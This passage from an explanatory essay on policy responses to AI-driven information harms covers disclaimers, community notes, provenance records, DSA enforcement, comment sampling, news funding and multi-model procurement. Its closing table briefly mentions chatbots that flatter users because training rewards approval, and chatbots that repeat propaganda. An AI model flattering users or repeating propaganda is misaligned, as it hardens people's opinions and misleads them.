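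Most AI-generated campaign ads in 2026 carried no disclaimer, and sponsors may have left it off because it can hurt their own candidate. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University reported in 2024 that a disclaimer on an attack ad made people think worse of the candidate who ran it, even when the use of AI was harmless. This effect may deter deception, but it also penalises honest sponsors and rewards those who ignore the rule. A disclaimer rule also would not have stopped Steve Kramer, who was already willing to fake his caller ID.

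### Notes and fact-checks

Readers learn more from a note explaining what is wrong with a post than from a label. On X, volunteers write such notes, and the platform shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system in 2025.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, found that posts on X received about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared than they would have received without it. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. Many proposed notes are never shown because raters from opposing sides do not agree on them. Requiring this agreement makes it hard for one faction to control the system, but it also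 means that notes on the most divisive subjects appear late or not at all.

Surveys provide stronger evidence for professional fact-checks. Cameron Martel and David Rand reported in 2024 that warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief in false posts by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. They also reported that the warnings worked, though less well, on people who distrusted fact-checkers. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 46%, because that figure measures real behaviour on a platform. Professionals also check far fewer posts than users write.

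Community notes may depend on professional fact-checking rather than offer an alternative to it. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that notes cited fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested, and relied on them especially for claims that were part of a larger false story. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore weaken its volunteers' notes.

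### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file that shows what device or program made the file and what edits followed. Labels and notes warn people about doubtful material, while a provenance record can help them trust a genuine recording. It therefore addresses the doubt that lets liars dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

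The earlier example of the mayor and the bribe shows both the benefit and a hidden cost. With no records, a video raised the resident's belief in the mayor's guilt to 0.67 when convincing fakes appeared 40% of the time. Now suppose that half of genuine videos carry a record and that forgers manage to attach one to 1% of fakes. The resident's belief after seeing a video with a record is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

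and after seeing a video without one it is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

A video with a record made by the camera is again strong evidence. But a resident who sees a genuine video without one still can't tell whether it is real, because most fakes lack a record too. A witness whose old phone doesn't make these records becomes easier to dismiss than before, at least until nearly all cameras make them.

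Provenance records also have to reach viewers to be useful. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content but does not require platforms to display the marks. Article 35 of the DSA can fill this gap for the largest platforms because it lists marking deepfakes as a possible countermeasure.

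### Ranking

A change to the ranking affects every post, including those nobody has checked. The DSA lets the Commission demand such changes. In November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok, whose feed shows more videos about sadness or body image to people who watch them. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but its algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission suggested TikTok rely more on users' stated preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal.

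The evidence on such changes is mixed. In the earlier feed experiments, reducing partisan hostility had a small effect on attitudes, while a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect. Regulators therefore have more evidence for targeting a particular signal than for ordering platforms to switch off their algorithms. Even a targeted change needs testing, because a feed based on users' stated preferences would also show hostile posts to committed partisans who asked for them.

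### Public offices, newsrooms and buyers of AI

Some of the harm occurs where no platform is involved. A government agency that receives too many public comments, for example, can check who sent them. In 2017 the FCC received about 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Internet companies had funded a campaign that submitted 8.5 million comments in the names of real people, mostly without their knowledge, and one college student had sent 7.7 million under invented names. A simple identity check would have stopped most of the fake comments, but it would also deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees reporting on their employers.

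Identity checks do not stop real citizens from using AI to send many versions of a comment, but they let staff sample people instead of comments. In the earlier model, 2,000 people sent ten comments each, staff chose from all 20,000, and nobody had a reason to stop. If staff instead pick 1,000 of those people at random and read one comment from each, everyone has a 50% chance of being read however many comments they send, so nobody has an incentive to send more.

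Sampling can still miss the farmer who knows about the well. Software can help by grouping comments that make the same argument, so that staff read at least one from each group. Staff then need to check the software's sorting. If they read 300 randomly chosen comments that it classed as repetitive and find nothing new, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the comments in that class contain something new. But if the class holds 19,000 comments, almost 190 of them could contain something new.

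Newsrooms need money more than rules. In the example of the $20,000 investigation, losing a third of its million visits left the newspaper almost $7,000 short. Canada gives qualifying news organisations a tax credit worth up to 35% of newsroom wages. If the whole cost of the investigation were wages, the full credit would reduce it to $13,000, which the roughly $13,300 from the remaining visits would cover. But the credit also applies to the rewritten press release, and somebody has to decide which organisations qualify as news.

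Governments can also require large technology platforms to pay for news. After Canada passed such a law, Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in the country in August 2023. Public funding avoids such retaliation but makes newspapers more dependent on the government they report on. A tax credit with fixed criteria gives officials less room for favouritism than grants they award case by case.

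Institutions that buy AI can reduce their dependence on one developer's slant by using several. Suppose that each model typically leans about 5 points to one side on some question. If an institution uses *k* models equally and the correlation between their leans is *r*, the average lean is typically

5 × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

With four independent models this is 2.5 points, half the original. With a correlation of 0.6 it is 4.2 points, so the institution gains little from managing four suppliers. The correlation may well be high. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared many models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Hacker and colleagues place this danger at the level of several models. Buyers should therefore test whether their suppliers' models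 make different mistakes.

Using several models can also be unfair, since two people with identical claims for a benefit could get different decisions. An agency can avoid this by running every claim through two models and sending the claim to an official when the results differ. The agency would still miss mistakes that both models make.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that the DSA's risk categories are too vague to guide anyone. Among the objections Hacker and colleagues report are that experts in different fields can model the same risk in incompatible ways, with no principled method for choosing between them, and that a vague mandate gives officials political power that voters never clearly granted. Defenders reply that a precise list would soon be out of date. The DSA became law in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and its broad wording let the Commission open a case about Grok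 without waiting for new legislation. But vagueness also helps companies, as when X left Grok out of its reports. Vergnolle proposes that the Commission clearly define which built-in systems a platform must assess.

The category of harm to public debate is more worrying because most of the speech it covers is lawful. In August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Musk to warn about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. No removal order followed, but a platform that faces large fines may act on a warning alone. Defenders reply that the law also requires platforms to protect freedom of expression, and that many of its remedies do not depend on anyone's opinions. Regulators can tell TikTok to give less weight to viewing time, for example,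 without judging what any video says, whereas asking a platform to reduce "divisive" posts would require an official or a company to decide which posts those are.

Audits offer only limited reassurance. Large platforms choose and pay the firms that audit them each year, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client. Companies can also satisfy a measure without fixing the problem behind it. X promised Ofcom to review reports of suspected hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and its first figures showed that it had. Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed the illegal material, and plans to check X's figures against its own tests. Outside researchers could provide another check, and the DSA gives them a right to platforms' data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply,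 according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

There is little proof that risk assessments change what happens to users. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures. *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (The Brussels Times) reports that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in about a year, most before anyone reported them, according to *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* (Infokava). Neither the number of removals nor the number of assessments measures how many people lost money.

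Supporters can point to cases where a duty to assess risk changed a product. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that paid people to watch videos, without first assessing whether this would be addictive. The Commission opened a case, and within four months TikTok had agreed to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently. In Britain, Ofcom found while investigating Grok that some accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X, and X closed the gap before any ruling.

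Those changes came after a regulator had stepped in, so they are better evidence for enforcement than for self-assessment. They also removed a specific feature or fault. It would be much harder to show that a rule had reduced a diffuse harm, such as a loss of trust or variety, because a regulator would need to know what would have happened without the rule. The regulator could find out more by first introducing some requirements in a few randomly chosen regions.

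Measures work best when they act on the cause of a harm, which is often not where people notice the damage. The table below matches the main harms to measures that address their causes.

| Harm | Cause | Measure that acts on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A faked call in a politician's voice | Cheap cloning of other people's voices, and callers whom carriers do not check | Proof of consent for voice cloning; customer checks by telephone companies |
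| Sexualised images of real people on a platform | A tool without safeguards, joined to a large audience | Safeguards in the tool; risk assessment before launch |
| Covert networks of fake accounts | One operator can pose as many independent people | Detection of coordinated accounts by platforms and AI developers |
| Articles by invented journalists | Editors trust contributors whom nobody has verified | Identity checks by editors and syndicators |
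| Chatbots that repeat propaganda | Reliable sources have published little on the subject | Accurate answers to obscure questions; chatbots that admit a lack of good sources |
| Genuine evidence dismissed as fake | People cannot confirm where a recording came from | Provenance records that platforms preserve and display |
| Hostile or distressing feeds | Ranking that rewards attention | Changes to particular ranking signals, tested before and after |
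| Flattery that hardens opinions | Training that rewards users' approval | Changes to training, adopted by competing developers together |
| One slant repeated to millions | Many people and institutions rely on the same model | Tests for slant; several suppliers whose models make different mistakes |
| Public comments that nobody can read | Writing costs almost nothing, while staff time is limited | Sampling of verified people; grouping of comments by argument |
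| Less original reporting | Readers get the answer without visiting the source | Wage subsidies or payments for reporting |
| Skills that fade or never develop | AI does the work that used to provide practice | Assistants that guide learners; regular practice without AI |
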